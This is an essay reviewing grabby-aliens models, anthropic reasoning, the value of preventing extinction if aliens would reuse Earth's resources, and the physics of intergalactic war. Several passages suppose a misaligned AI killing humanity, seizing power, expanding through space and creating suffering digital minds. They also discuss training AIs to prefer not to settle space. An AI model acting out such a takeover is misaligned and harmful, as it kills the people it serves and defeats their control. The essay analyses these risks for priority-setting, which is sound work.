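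Earth's history gives a rough value for *n*, the number of hard steps. On the rare planets that complete every step while still habitable, the steps and the time left over afterward form *n* + 1 intervals of about the same average length, however difficult each step is. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain. Setting 5.4 / (*n* + 1) equal to 1.1 gives an *n* of about 3.9. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, and using that interval instead of the 1.1 billion gives 12.5. Hanson and his colleagues use 6 as a middle value and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

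With numbers like these, humanity looks strangely early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some 2,000 times longer, and the power law makes civilizations much more likely to arise on their planets. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years and there are at least three hard steps, fewer than 1% of civilizations should appear as early as ours did.

Grabby civilizations would explain this by setting a deadline. If they fill all of space within the next several billion years, other civilizations can arise in unoccupied space only before then. The comparison therefore excludes the trillions of years afterward, when most civilizations would otherwise have appeared.

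Hanson and his colleagues use the same idea to estimate the birth rate of grabby civilizations. They treat our date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin, whether or not our descendants become one. If these civilizations were much more common, they would have filled space already, and if they were much rarer, the deadline would be so distant that we would be early again. Our date alone lets them estimate the rate to within about a factor of two.

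Hanson and his colleagues conclude from the empty sky that grabby civilizations spread at more than half the speed of light. A formula in Olson and Ord (2021), *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, helps explain why. If civilizations spread at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, then of all those whose light could have reached us by now, a share *v*³ would have arrived themselves. At half the speed of light, that share is one in eight, and the other seven should be visible. At 90% of the speed of light, it is 73%. If a civilization had already taken our planet's place, we would not be here to see it, so an empty sky is easier to explain if expansion is fast.

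Their main estimates are:

- Grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe.
- Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the density of galaxies they assume, that is a sphere with a radius of roughly 230 million to 1.5 billion light years.
- Our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

The model implies that we are unlikely to find quiet civilizations nearby unless they far outnumber grabby ones. With six hard steps, we should expect at least one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are over 10,000 quiet civilizations for each grabby one. For us to expect one to be active there now, if each lasts a million years, the ratio must exceed 10 million. Anyone who expects to find one should therefore think that civilizations like ours almost never expand.

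### Whether our date needs explaining

Earlier models by the physicist S. Jay Olson have no hard steps, and humanity's arrival date is unremarkable in them. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, assumes that civilizations appear at a rate proportional to the number of Earth-like planets that are between 4.5 and 6 billion years old and have had no recent gamma-ray burst nearby. Under this assumption, humanity arrives slightly before the average date even if no civilization ever expands.

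In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a 2022 report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tristan Cook keeps the original model's hard steps but does not reproduce its main conclusion. Using what he takes to be the same rule of reasoning, he finds about an 85% chance that no other grabby civilization will appear in our part of the universe.

He thinks the disagreement comes from comparing humanity with two different groups. Hanson and his colleagues estimate the number of hard steps by treating Earth as typical of planets that stay habitable for about 5 billion years, but they measure our earliness against civilizations on every kind of planet. If we use only the first group, there are probably several hard steps, but we aren't early, because almost all such planets will have stopped being habitable within about 50 billion years. If we use only the second, our date is evidence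 against the combination of many hard steps and very long-lived planets. The easiest way to make humanity typical is to suppose that planets around small, long-lived stars never produce civilizations, and then no deadline is needed.

Hanson and his colleagues had considered the possibility that planets around small stars (red dwarfs) might be uninhabitable. These planets face problems such as intense flares, and many keep one side permanently towards their star. But these are obstacles to life that develops as it did on Earth, and many of them would hardly matter on a world covered by ocean. Cook's result depends on whether such planets are habitable. When he assumed that the longest-lived habitable planets last at least 30 billion years, and spread his initial confidence evenly over the other unknowns, the chance of being alone fell to 59%. It fell to 40% when he dropped the assumption that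 we would see grabby civilizations from a distance. So much of the dispute is about the habitability of red dwarf planets, which astronomers can study.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) defends a simpler model of expansion because every added assumption gives critics a reason to dismiss the whole model. The debate over hard steps is a fair example of this.

### One set of facts, several answers

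Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to reason from our own existence. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) illustrates this with three hypotheses, considered equally likely at the start: civilizations arise once per 10¹⁰ stars, once per 10²⁰ or once per 10³⁰. Under the first, the observable universe would contain a trillion civilizations, and some of them would surely have reached us, so we can discard it. Under the second, it would contain about 100, and under the third, almost certainly none besides ours.

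What happens next depends on the rule:

- Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), in the version Finnveden uses, the last two hypotheses stay equally likely. In a big enough universe someone like us exists either way.
- Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the second hypothesis becomes 10 billion times as likely as the third, because it implies 10 billion times as many civilizations like ours.
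- Someone who chooses for all her copies, and who cares about total welfare, acts as an SIA follower would, since her choice is repeated 10 billion times as often if the second hypothesis is true.

Finnveden's full calculation starts with a median guess that life begins on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰. SIA outweighs this guess, and once he also accounts for the empty sky, the median chance that an Earth-like planet produces an intergalactic civilization is 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷. He then simulates expansion at 80% of the speed of light from the Big Bang onwards. Averaged over his uncertainty, ships from Earth would arrive first at only 5% of the reachable universe, and other civilizations would already hold the rest.

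Cook compared the rules under three starting assumptions about how easily civilizations arise. The table gives the resulting confidence that we are alone in the observable universe. In the two rows on choosing for all copies, the figure is instead how far one should *act* as if we were alone.

| Rule | Civilizations arise easily | Middle case | Civilizations rarely arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
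| All copies, total welfare | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| All copies, average welfare | 70% | 89% | 94% |
| SSA, among civilizations that have not yet expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |

The answer varies far more down a column than along a row. Valuing average welfare gives a high figure because our descendants could hardly change the average in a crowded universe. Cook adds that profitable trade with other civilizations could reverse this, since our descendants would then influence more than their own territory.

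The models report their results in different units, but most can be converted into the share of space that expanding civilizations hold today. The figures for Olson and Finnveden below follow from their formulas:

| Model | Treatment of our existence | Share of space already taken |
|---|---|---|
| Olson | SSA, humanity at the average date | 6% |
| Olson | SSA, the birth rate that best fits our date | 22% |
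| Olson | SSA, humanity unusually late | 85% |
| Hanson and colleagues | Our date is a random draw | 40–50% |
| Finnveden | SIA, or choosing for all copies | 49% at his median |
| Cook | SSA | Probably none |
| Cook | The single world that best fits the data | 22% |

The agreement between Hanson and Finnveden is less impressive than it looks. Let *x* be the average number of expanding civilizations that would have reached any given place by now, so that a fraction e⁻ˣ of space is still empty. The number of civilizations like ours is then proportional to *x*e⁻ˣ, because a higher birth rate produces more civilizations but leaves less empty space for them to arise in. If we start by treating every order of magnitude for the birth rate as equally likely, SIA makes the probability density of *x* proportional to e⁻ˣ. The median *x* is then 0.69, at which half of space is taken, and every share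 of space taken from 0% to 100% is equally likely. This calculation uses no facts about stars or planets, which helps explain why Finnveden's results barely changed when he varied his assumptions about them.

Olson and Ord show that SIA also lowers the estimated chance that a civilization like ours will ever expand, because a universe in which few civilizations expand has room for more like ours. Someone who began with equal confidence in a 1% chance and a 100% chance would end up 99% confident that the chance is 1%. They find that every independent cause of failure to expand becomes more likely, including extinction. An AI takeover need not count as such a failure, because the AI itself might expand, as Cook points out. SIA therefore raises the estimated probability of disasters that leave nobody to expand, and of civilizations choosing not to expand.

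The same reasoning favours slow ships, and we can check this prediction. Suppose someone initially thinks a maximum speed of 10% of the speed of light is as likely as one of 90%. SIA would make her 99.9% sure of the lower speed. Her confidence should drop to about 63% if a survey able to detect half of all visible expanding civilizations then found none, and return to 50% if a perfect survey found none. Olson and Ord regard early progress on very fast probes as a test, because if such speeds come to look practical, something is wrong with SIA or with their picture of the universe.

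### Whether expansion would be visible

Any civilization that uses a large part of a galaxy's starlight has to give that energy off as heat, which should be visible in infrared. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2026) describes an earlier survey that looked for this heat in about 100,000 objects. Dusty galaxies also glow in the infrared, so the survey could rule out only civilizations that capture more than about 50–80% of the starlight. Another search covered some three million galaxies and found nothing, but it would have detected only galaxies that were completely enclosed and very cold. Radio searches set tighter limits on civilizations that want attention. According to *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025), at most about one galaxy in a million has an extremely powerful narrow-band beacon.

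These searches are weaker evidence about grabby civilizations than the number of galaxies surveyed suggests. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) uses the standard rule that if none of *N* galaxies shows a signal, then with 95% confidence no more than about 3/*N* of galaxies have one. A thousand galaxies without a signal would give a limit of 0.3%. But a grabby civilization takes every galaxy in a huge region and none outside it, so a thousand neighbouring galaxies count as little more than one observation. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) repeats Olson's estimate that the nearest such regions are about a billion light years away.

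Olson calculates that a visible region would typically cover around 1% of the sky, so he recommends narrow surveys that look very deep in many directions. The total expected coverage depends mostly on how fast the civilizations expand. If they arise at the rate that best fits the date when we appeared, their regions would together cover 39% of the sky at a tenth of the speed of light, 3% at half, and 0.07% at nine tenths. The most capable civilizations would be the hardest to see before they arrived, because they would expand the fastest.

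*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) objects that if civilizations fill most regions but not ours, our location is special, which cosmologists are reluctant to assume. The objection is weaker if civilizations fill only half of space.

Expansion might also be hard to see at any distance. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, expects AI-run civilizations to spread through small machines that observe, store records and make repairs, without harvesting whole stars. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy and could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years. If each probe built two or three more from local materials, there could be a million to a billion probes within a few million years.

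If Ivliev is right about their habits, astronomers doing infrared surveys are looking for the wrong thing. He still concludes that no long-lived civilization with this technology arose within reach of us, since its probes should be here and nobody has found any. But the absence of reports isn't enough to support that conclusion, because a dormant 10-kilogram object somewhere in the Solar System would be very easy to miss.

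If alien territory looks only slightly different from the rest of space, the grabby aliens model loses its evidence about how fast aliens expand, but we can still use the fact that we aren't inside their territory. Hanson and his colleagues suggest looking for faint circular borders in the sky. If we could be inside alien territory without noticing, as might be possible with Ivliev's probes, the model loses both pieces of evidence.

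### Whether advanced AIs would expand

A universe full of advanced AIs might still look empty if they had no use for more galaxies. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* argues that the benefits of material resources often grow only logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same benefit. If that benefit is one unit, expanding from one star to a galaxy of 10¹¹ stars would add 11 units, and expanding from there to a million such galaxies would add 6 more.

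Six units is a modest return on a million galaxies, but it may be worth the few resources a civilization would have to commit. Olson notes that the civilization has to build only the first self-replicating spacecraft, which then builds the rest from materials it finds. Diminishing returns would stop expansion only if the benefits levelled off completely, or if spreading had some other drawback, such as the risk of losing control of the probes.

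Restraint could explain the empty sky only if almost all AIs shared it, including badly designed ones. If 10,000 civilizations arise and 99% of them stay at home, 100 still expand. Hanson and his colleagues expect selection to favor the groups that spread, since those groups will end up holding most of the territory. Ivliev reports an argument by Sergey Popov that AI advisers would talk civilizations out of expanding for prestige or romance. But an AI might have other reasons to expand, such as storing distant copies of its records as insurance or pursuing a goal that more matter would serve.

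### What one example can show

The firmest result is an upper limit on how common expanding civilizations are. On Finnveden's figures, about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ planets could have produced a civilization in time for it to reach us. If one planet in 10¹⁵ had done so, we should expect about 17 arrivals, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 36 million. Expanding civilizations must therefore be rarer than one per 10¹⁵ planets, provided that intergalactic travel is possible and we would notice visitors. This limit holds under all the rules in Cook's table.

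There is no comparable lower limit. Our existence shows that a civilization can arise, but we would observe this whether the observable universe contained a million others or none. To derive a minimum number, a model has to add SIA, a concern for all one's copies, or the claim that our date is typical of some larger group. We can't test such a claim by counting civilizations, because we know of only one and it has not expanded. We could learn more about the early steps by finding a second, independent origin of life, and more about the dates by studying red dwarf planets.

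Even in scenarios where grabby civilizations are common, the wait to see one is long. Cook's best-fitting scenario has about 7,000 of them in a volume the size of the observable universe. If none is visible already, the chance that light from one reaches Earth in the next hundred years is about one in 20 million, and the median wait is 1.5 billion years. Cook thinks his results matter mainly for the design of AI, because an AI built this century might fix the values and commitments that our civilization still has when it meets another.

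## Whether aliens would use the resources humanity leaves

Cook's estimates of how crowded the universe is also matter for judging how bad human extinction would be. If another expanding civilization would later settle the galaxies that humanity fails to settle, extinction would mostly change who uses them. The usual argument for preventing extinction, which goes back to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, instead counts every one of those galaxies as lost.

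In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), Maxime Riché tries to work out how much this should change priorities, using two hypotheses. The saturation hypothesis is that expanding civilizations will use most of the resources humanity could take, whether or not humanity does. The similarity hypothesis is that other civilizations would create about as much value from those resources as ours would. If both are true, preventing extinction does much less for the far future than most people who work on it assume.

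### How much others would recover

If a civilization from Earth never set out into space, other civilizations might take some of the resources it would have taken. Riché measures saturation as the share they would take. Nobody knows how many other civilizations there are, so he averages this share over possible worlds, weighting each world by its probability multiplied by the amount of resources our choices control there.

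His conservative figure, 64%, comes from Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*. In its simulations, if Earth's civilization never expanded, others would settle 64% of the territory it would have taken, and the rest would stay empty forever. When Finnveden changed his assumptions about when planets form and how long civilizations take to appear, that share ranged from 49% to 81%. He said in the comments that he would trust a range of about 30% to 95%.

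Riché got his best guess, 84%, by measuring areas on a graph in Cook's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, so the second digit means little.

Both figures depend on counting the choices of exact copies of us elsewhere in a large world. Without the copies, Riché puts the share below 1% on Finnveden's model and below 50% on Cook's. (Finnveden's limit is so low because he started from a guess that life is extremely rare.)

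The choice of decision theory can change our estimate of how much territory aliens would take. Suppose only two worlds are possible, and they are equally likely. The sparse world contains one copy of us, which could settle its whole reachable universe, and nobody else would ever come. The crowded world contains 1,000 copies of us, far apart. Each could settle 5% of its reachable universe, and its neighbours would take 95% of that territory if it died out.

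Someone who counts only her own copy gives the sparse world a weight of 1 and the crowded world a weight of 0.05. On average, others recover 4.5% of what her choice could have affected. Someone who chooses for all her copies gives the crowded world a weight of 50, because 1,000 copies control 5% each, and the average recovered rises to 93%. The two people agree about what aliens would do in each world, but their percentages differ because each is a share of what that person thinks her choice controls.

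Riché attributes the low figures to causal decision theory (CDT), but a causal decision theorist who accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA) would get the high ones, because SIA favours the crowded world as strongly as counting copies does. So the saturation hypothesis fails mainly for people who both reject SIA and don't treat their decisions as also deciding for their copies. It can also fail for average utilitarians, who should usually act as if we were alone, according to Cook's results.

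### Whether others would use the resources as well

Riché argues that if we know nothing that sets humanity apart from other civilizations, we should expect its future to be about as valuable as theirs. To conclude otherwise, we would need evidence that humans are unusual and some idea of how the difference would affect a civilization billions of years later. He guesses, speculatively, that other civilizations would produce 95–99% as much value as humanity from each unit of resources.

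*The Convergent Path to the Stars* adds that whoever shapes an expanding civilization has already won a series of contests, each of which narrows the range of possible winners. Life based on carbon and water probably appears earliest and most often, so it would take most of the space. It needs a planet large enough to hold an atmosphere but not so large that thick gas blocks the light. The species that gets furthest is probably social, lives on land and learns easily from its own kind. Within that species, societies that reward science and trade overtake the rest, and companies that sell digital products are best placed to build advanced AI. On Earth, most of the influence might end up with the top 10 to 10,000 people in AI.

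The essay gives only the case in favour. The later contests it describes all come from Earth's history, so relying on them assumes that Earth is typical. They also select for the ability to win, and two civilizations could be equally good at winning even if only one of them minds suffering.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* reaches the opposite conclusion about similarity. What we would value after careful reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the structure of the human brain, so a civilization descended from humans is more likely to share those values than one descended from anything else. This argument holds even if humans are no kinder than aliens, because the person judging is human. Ignorance about the far future makes the difference smaller but doesn't remove it, unless that person is unsure whether her own values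 are the right ones.

The evidence about human kindness is mixed. Riché quotes a 2021 essay by DiGiovanni, who notes that humans have extended moral concern from their tribes to strangers and partly to animals. But humans have also built factory farms and committed genocide, and their planned aggression is unusual among primates. Because this evidence covers only our own species, it doesn't show how kind we are compared with aliens.

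The philosopher Will MacAskill raised another difficulty in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. If people's efforts could make humanity's future much better or much worse, it is unclear which of those futures we should expect aliens to match. Choosing the one we are heading for now seems arbitrary. MacAskill would ask instead whether we are doing better or worse than a civilization picked at random. Riché replied that the problem is small if our efforts change the future's value by less than about 1%. That may be true of one person's efforts, but if it were true of everyone's, there would be little point in following his recommendation to shift effort towards improving the future.

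### The cost of extinction

Let *s* be the share of humanity's resources that others would recover, and let *v* be the value they would get from each unit, relative to what we would get. If the value of our own use is 1, the value after our extinction is *sv*, so extinction costs

1 − *sv*.

| Value of alien use relative to ours (*v*) | Loss if others recover 64% | Loss if others recover 84% |
|---|---|---|
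| 1 (as good as ours) | 36% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 58% |
| 0 (worthless) | 100% | 100% |
| −1 (as bad as ours is good) | 164% | 184% |

Riché lowers *v* to 0.9 for his overall estimate. With *s* at 0.84, *sv* is about 0.75 and the loss is about 25%. Someone who thinks alien civilizations are half as good as ours would still put the loss at more than half of the value at stake, and someone who sees no value in them has no reason to change anything. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) would raise *v* for those who accept it.

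MacAskill said the argument had been one of his reasons for favouring work on the quality of the future over work on survival, but that it could reduce the value of preventing extinction at most tenfold. Even the 16% in the table is only a sixfold reduction. A reduction of that size could decide between two projects that were otherwise close, but not between projects that differ a thousandfold.

This reduction does not apply to work on the quality of the future. If humanity survives, a better civilization does more good with each galaxy it holds, whatever aliens would otherwise have done with that galaxy. But improving the future and preventing extinction also make each other more valuable. Suppose the average alien civilization would achieve 0.4 of what is possible with its resources and ours would achieve 0.5. With *s* at 0.84, our extinction would lose 0.5 − 0.84 × 0.4, or about 0.16.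 If people improved our prospects to 0.8, extinction would lose about 0.46, making survival nearly three times as important.

Some people's values give them a stronger reason to leave resources to aliens. Michael St Jules, another participant in the debate, values making people happy but not creating more happy people. MacAskill pointed out that nearly everything we do now changes which of our descendants will exist, so we can hardly benefit any particular one of them. Distant aliens will be the same individuals whatever we do today, so we could benefit them by leaving them our share of space.

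The formula covers only the use of distant resources, not the deaths an extinction would cause. The ordinary reasons for not wanting everyone to die remain just as strong.

### Catastrophes that leave space open

The calculation assumes that nobody from Earth takes the resources. A pandemic or nuclear war that killed everyone would leave them for others, but a misaligned AI might kill everyone and then expand. *Alien colonization of Earth’s impact the the relative importance*, a forum discussion, describes a region where each civilization can reach its own 100 galaxies and its neighbours' galaxies. After a biological disaster, a neighbour could use the empty galaxies for something we would value, but after an AI takeover, the AI would probably fill all 100 first.

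A commenter in the discussion estimated how much better it is to prevent an AI takeover than to prevent extinction, using Finnveden's rounded figure that about 30% of our territory would stay empty without us. If aliens are as good as humans and the AI's civilization is worth nothing, extinction loses that 30% and a takeover loses everything, so preventing the takeover is about three times as good as preventing extinction. With Riché's 84%, it would be about six times as good, or 1.7 times if aliens are only half as good as humans. All these figures assume that the first to settle a galaxy can keep it.

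Another commenter doubted that AI catastrophes would all look like this. Nobody has yet built an AI that could cause one, and some proposed scenarios do not involve a single system that spreads through space. Riché suggests that an AI might kill everyone and go no further because wiping out humanity could take less ability than surviving afterwards without human labour. If half of all takeovers ended that way, and aliens were as good as us, the expected loss from a takeover would be 58% instead of 100%, still well above 16%.

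For this reason MacAskill separates human extinction from total extinction, in which no intelligent life from Earth survives in any form, including AI. He put the chance of passing the point of no return for total extinction this century at perhaps 1–5%. Another participant, finm, put the chance of total extinction well below 1%, finding it hard to imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI behind. On these definitions, most AI safety work improves the future of whatever survives, and Riché's argument does little to weaken the case for it.

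Riché illustrates how priorities would move with a model in which Earth has a 50% chance of producing an aligned expanding civilization, worth 1, a 25% chance of producing a misaligned one, worth 0, and a 25% chance of producing neither. If a civilization does expand from Earth, its average value is therefore 0.67. With *sv* at 0.75, space left to others is worth three quarters of that, or 0.5.

| Moving one percentage point of probability | Value if others recover nothing | Value if *sv* is 0.75 |
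|---|---|---|
| From no expansion to expansion of either kind | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| From misaligned expansion to no expansion | 0 | 0.50 |
| From misaligned expansion to aligned expansion | 1 | 1 |

Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone belongs in the top row, and alignment research in the bottom row. The middle row is what Riché calls "Plan B", which is to make sure that an AI we fail to align at least doesn't settle space. He suggests training early systems to prefer not to settle space, and removing that preference later if they turn out to accept correction. But if an AI has seized power, its training did little to control it, so training might not have instilled this preference either.

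In the model, the similarity hypothesis means that aliens fail nearly as often as we do. If the chance of an aligned civilization is only 1%, space left to others is worth only about 0.015. Expecting disaster on Earth is therefore no reason to leave the universe to others, unless Earth is unusually likely to fail.

Tyler John, an AI researcher and philanthropic adviser, asked Riché how letting other civilizations take over differs from releasing a misaligned AI. Riché answered that an alien civilization still has its own chance of getting AI right, whereas a misaligned AI has already failed.

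By this argument, measures that restrain early AI systems without aligning them could backfire. They might prevent a weak AI from killing everyone, but a stronger one might later take over and spread. If only distant resources count, the earlier disaster could be the better outcome. Riché thinks this is unlikely to make such measures harmful overall. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would die in the earlier disaster and the extra time the measures could give alignment research.

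Preventing pandemics and nuclear war also has long-term value beyond preventing extinction. Such disasters are much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone, and the survivors might rebuild with worse values or develop AI less carefully. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing these partial collapses does half as much for the long-term future as preventing extinction. If the value of preventing extinction fell to 16% of its original level and the value of preventing partial collapses stayed the same, the work would keep 44% of its long-term value.

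### Successors on Earth and the cost of waiting

Another species from Earth could also use the resources humanity leaves. Earth may stay habitable for another one or two billion years, and a catastrophe that killed only humans would leave many other animals alive. If the descendants of one of these animals built an expanding civilization, it could take most of what humanity would have taken, even if there were no aliens. This possibility matters most to people who reject the high estimates of how much aliens would recover. If they think aliens would recover nothing, but see a 30% chance of a successor on Earth whose civilization is as good as ours, the expected loss from extinction is 70% of what was at stake. If aliens would recover 84%, the same chance of a successor reduces the expected loss from 16% to 11%.

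The philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubted at Tremlett's symposium that a successor to humanity would appear. Eyes and wings evolved several times, but he finds it plausible that evolution does not tend to repeat a culture that accumulates technology over generations. If so, an engineered pandemic could end intelligent life on Earth while hardly affecting other species. In the hard-steps models, if the step from clever animals to technology was one of the hard ones, it would normally take far longer than the time Earth has left.

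A successor's values are as uncertain as an alien's. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes Brian Tomasik, who thinks bonobos might have turned out more compassionate than humans, and chimpanzees or killer whales less. He suspects a random replacement for humans would be less compassionate, because humans value compassion a lot.

Waiting also wastes resources. At Ord's rate of loss, if a successor took 500 million years to appear, about a tenth of today's reachable universe would be out of its reach. Aliens might arrive tens of billions of years later than we would have, after many Sun-like stars had burned out. Riché guesses that this decay removes about 6% of what others would recover, which lowers his estimate from 84% to 79%. The loss would be larger if starlight were the only useful source of energy, and smaller if civilizations could use dark matter or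 the gas between stars.

### Futures worse than nothing

Some people expect the future to contain more bad than good. Tomasik argues in Reducing Suffering's *Ranking explanations of the Fermi paradox* that settling space would probably produce astronomically more suffering than life confined to a few planets would. Someone who agrees might think human extinction would be better than survival.

The possibility of alien settlement weakens the view that human extinction would be good because it prevents suffering, just as much as it weakens the opposite view. If aliens would settle 84% of the territory we would have settled, and create as much suffering per galaxy as we would, extinction would prevent only 16% of the suffering. If they would create more than about 1.2 times as much per galaxy, extinction would increase the total. If they would settle only 64%, the threshold is about 1.6 times.

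Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that people who are unsure whether the future will be good should therefore care more about preventing extinction. Suppose someone thinks a human future is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, so survival has no value on average. She also thinks an alien future would be worse by 0.5 in either case, because aliens are less likely to share her values. With 84% recovery, survival is better than extinction by 0.58 in the good case and 0.26 in the bad one, an average of 0.42. If she thought aliens were no worse than humans, the average would be zero.

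A misaligned AI could also do harm rather than just waste space. It might create vast numbers of digital minds to do its work and not care how they felt. If its civilization were worth −0.5, a takeover would lose 150% of what was at stake. Changing the AI's goals so that its civilization was worth zero would recover a third of that loss, even if humans never regained control.

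## The physics of war between galaxies

Estimates of how much worse an AI takeover is than extinction assume that whoever settles a galaxy first can keep it. If conquest were easy, aliens might later retake galaxies that a misaligned AI had filled, and a good civilization from Earth could lose everything it had settled. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge analyzes a war between two galaxies and concludes that the defender would have a strong advantage, though he warns that he isn't a physicist. Rob Wiblin presented the analysis in 2026 for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good.

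The war is between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. Each side uses the energy of its whole galaxy and has invented every useful technology that known physics allows, so neither can travel faster than light. Their weapons are lasers, fast projectiles and invasion fleets.

### Lasers

Each side has built Dyson spheres, swarms of collectors that capture most of a star's light, and can use them to power lasers. Firing together, the lasers could put 10³⁵ watts, the output of about 260 million Suns, on a spot a few hundred kilometres across. The defender gets no warning, because no signal can travel faster than the laser light.

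Blowing Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, which this beam would deliver in about a millisecond. Millidge says 10 microseconds and Wiblin says "a few microseconds", so both published figures are too low.

The other error is in the size of the laser. Light spreads as it travels, and an emitter of width *D* can make a spot no narrower than about

2.44 × wavelength × distance / *D*.

For green light and a spot 400 kilometres wide in the other galaxy, *D* is about 72 million kilometres, or half the distance from Earth to the Sun. Millidge says thousands of kilometres. An emitter 5,000 kilometres wide would make a spot about four times as wide as the Sun. (The same law applies to telescopes, and his figure for those is right.)

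An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, identifies this mistake but overcorrects, specifying an emitter at least a thousand times wider than its own formula requires. It also objects that lasers across a galaxy could not stay synchronized, since signals between stars take years. But each star could focus its own beam and fire on a schedule fixed long in advance, so the stars wouldn't have to work as a single lens. A Dyson sphere as wide as Earth's orbit would have plenty of room for an emitter of the correct size.

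Aiming the beam is the harder problem. The attacker sees its targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. To hit a target with a 400-kilometre spot, the attacker would need to know the target's velocity to within about 2.5 nanometres a second.

The attacker could use a wider beam against a planet. Spread over Earth's orbit, 10³⁵ watts would still be a billion times as intense as sunlight, and would deliver enough energy to blow Earth apart in about six days. The attacker would then need to know the Sun's velocity only to within about a millimetre a second. So planets and Dyson spheres remain easy targets despite the two errors.

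A habitat that can steer is much safer, because small changes in velocity add up over 5 million years:

| Change in velocity after the attacker last sees the habitat | How far off course it could be | Intensity of the beam if spread over that whole region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre a second | 1,050 times the Earth–Sun distance | About 900 times sunlight on Earth |
| 100 metres a second | 1.7 light years | About a tenth of sunlight |
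| 1 kilometre a second | 17 light years | About a thousandth of sunlight |

A change of 100 metres a second is little more than 1% of the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

### Projectiles and invasion fleets

A projectile can correct its aim in flight. Millidge imagines objects launched at 90% of the speed of light or more, with sensors to survey the defender's galaxy during the last ten thousand to a hundred thousand years of flight. They need no explosives because, at 90% of the speed of light, each kilogram carries kinetic energy equal to about 28 megatons of TNT. The attacker has to supply all of that energy.

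Projectiles also arrive after the light from their launch. At 90% of the speed of light, the gap is about 280,000 years (Millidge and Wiblin both say 250,000). It shrinks quickly at higher speeds:

| Speed, as a share of the speed of light | Longest possible warning | Energy per kilogram, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 278,000 years | 1 |
| 99% | 25,000 years | 4.7 times |
| 99.9% | 2,500 years | 17 times |

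An attacker can therefore remove 99% of the defender's warning time by using 17 times the energy. The defender may not notice the launch anyway, since it would be faint compared with a whole galaxy's other activity. Millidge expects the defender to rely on outposts far outside its galaxy, and on clouds of dust that would damage incoming projectiles and light them up. A gram of dust would hit a projectile with the energy of 28 kilotons of TNT.

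The defender's main advantage is that it doesn't have to destroy a projectile. A laser can burn off part of the projectile's surface, which blinds its sensors and pushes it off course, and it will then probably fly through the galaxy without hitting anything. The critique's objection is that this deflection takes a lot of energy, about 10²⁰ joules to push a billion-kilogram projectile sideways at 25 metres a second. But launching the projectile took about 10²⁶ joules, a million times as much.

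The critique also assumes that a defender who first sees a projectile one light-hour away has 4,000 seconds to deflect it. But the light takes an hour to reach the defender, which leaves at most 400 seconds, so the defender must push at least ten times as hard. Even then, the defender would use only about a hundred-thousandth of the energy the attacker used. Decoys, random swerves and swarms of small warheads would cause some shots to be wasted, but the defender could miss many times and still use less energy than the attacker.

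Invasion fleets are the weakest of the three weapons because they have to stop. A rocket with an exhaust speed of a tenth of the speed of light would need about 2.5 million kilograms of fuel to bring one kilogram to rest from 90% of the speed of light, and the attacker would have to accelerate all that fuel first. A magnetic sail could brake against the thin gas between galaxies without fuel, as the critique points out, but it would glow as it slowed. In either case the fleet would be visible for a long time, perhaps thousands of years, and would then face an enemy with all its industry nearby. Wiblin thinks fleets could matter only late in a war, after the other weapons had crippled the defender.

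### What preparation takes

A prepared defender gives up its Dyson spheres or treats them as expendable. It pulls the hydrogen out of its stars and divides it among billions of habitats, giving each enough fuel for billions of years. The habitats change course at random every few thousand years. The defender also hides spare factories and sensors on obscure orbits, cold and switched off until needed, and keeps weapons for a counterattack.

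The critique is right that scattering habitats does not hide them, since they give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones. But the attacker still sees that heat as it was millions of years earlier.

Scattering makes a civilization less efficient, because burning hydrogen in habitats yields less than a Dyson sphere would. It also slows thinking, because signals take time to cross the gaps between pieces of hardware. But a civilization that wants this protection has to scatter before war breaks out, since lasers give no warning. A peaceful AI that kept its hardware close together to think as fast as possible might leave itself open to attack.

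Millidge's conclusion still holds after the corrections for two prepared and equal sides at this distance, and it is probably right according to the critique as well. His further claim, that an attacker would lose more than it could gain, is less certain. Suppose an attacker uses 1% of its galaxy's output for 10 million years, which equals 100,000 years of full output. If victory would bring it a second galaxy's output for 100 billion years, the war is worth fighting at any chance of success above one in a million. Retaliation, or a defender who wrecked the galaxy before losing it, would raise that threshold. But for an AI that values every galaxy equally, a defence that takes few resources doesn't make war a bad investment unless it is also nearly certain to work.

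### Where the advantage could fail

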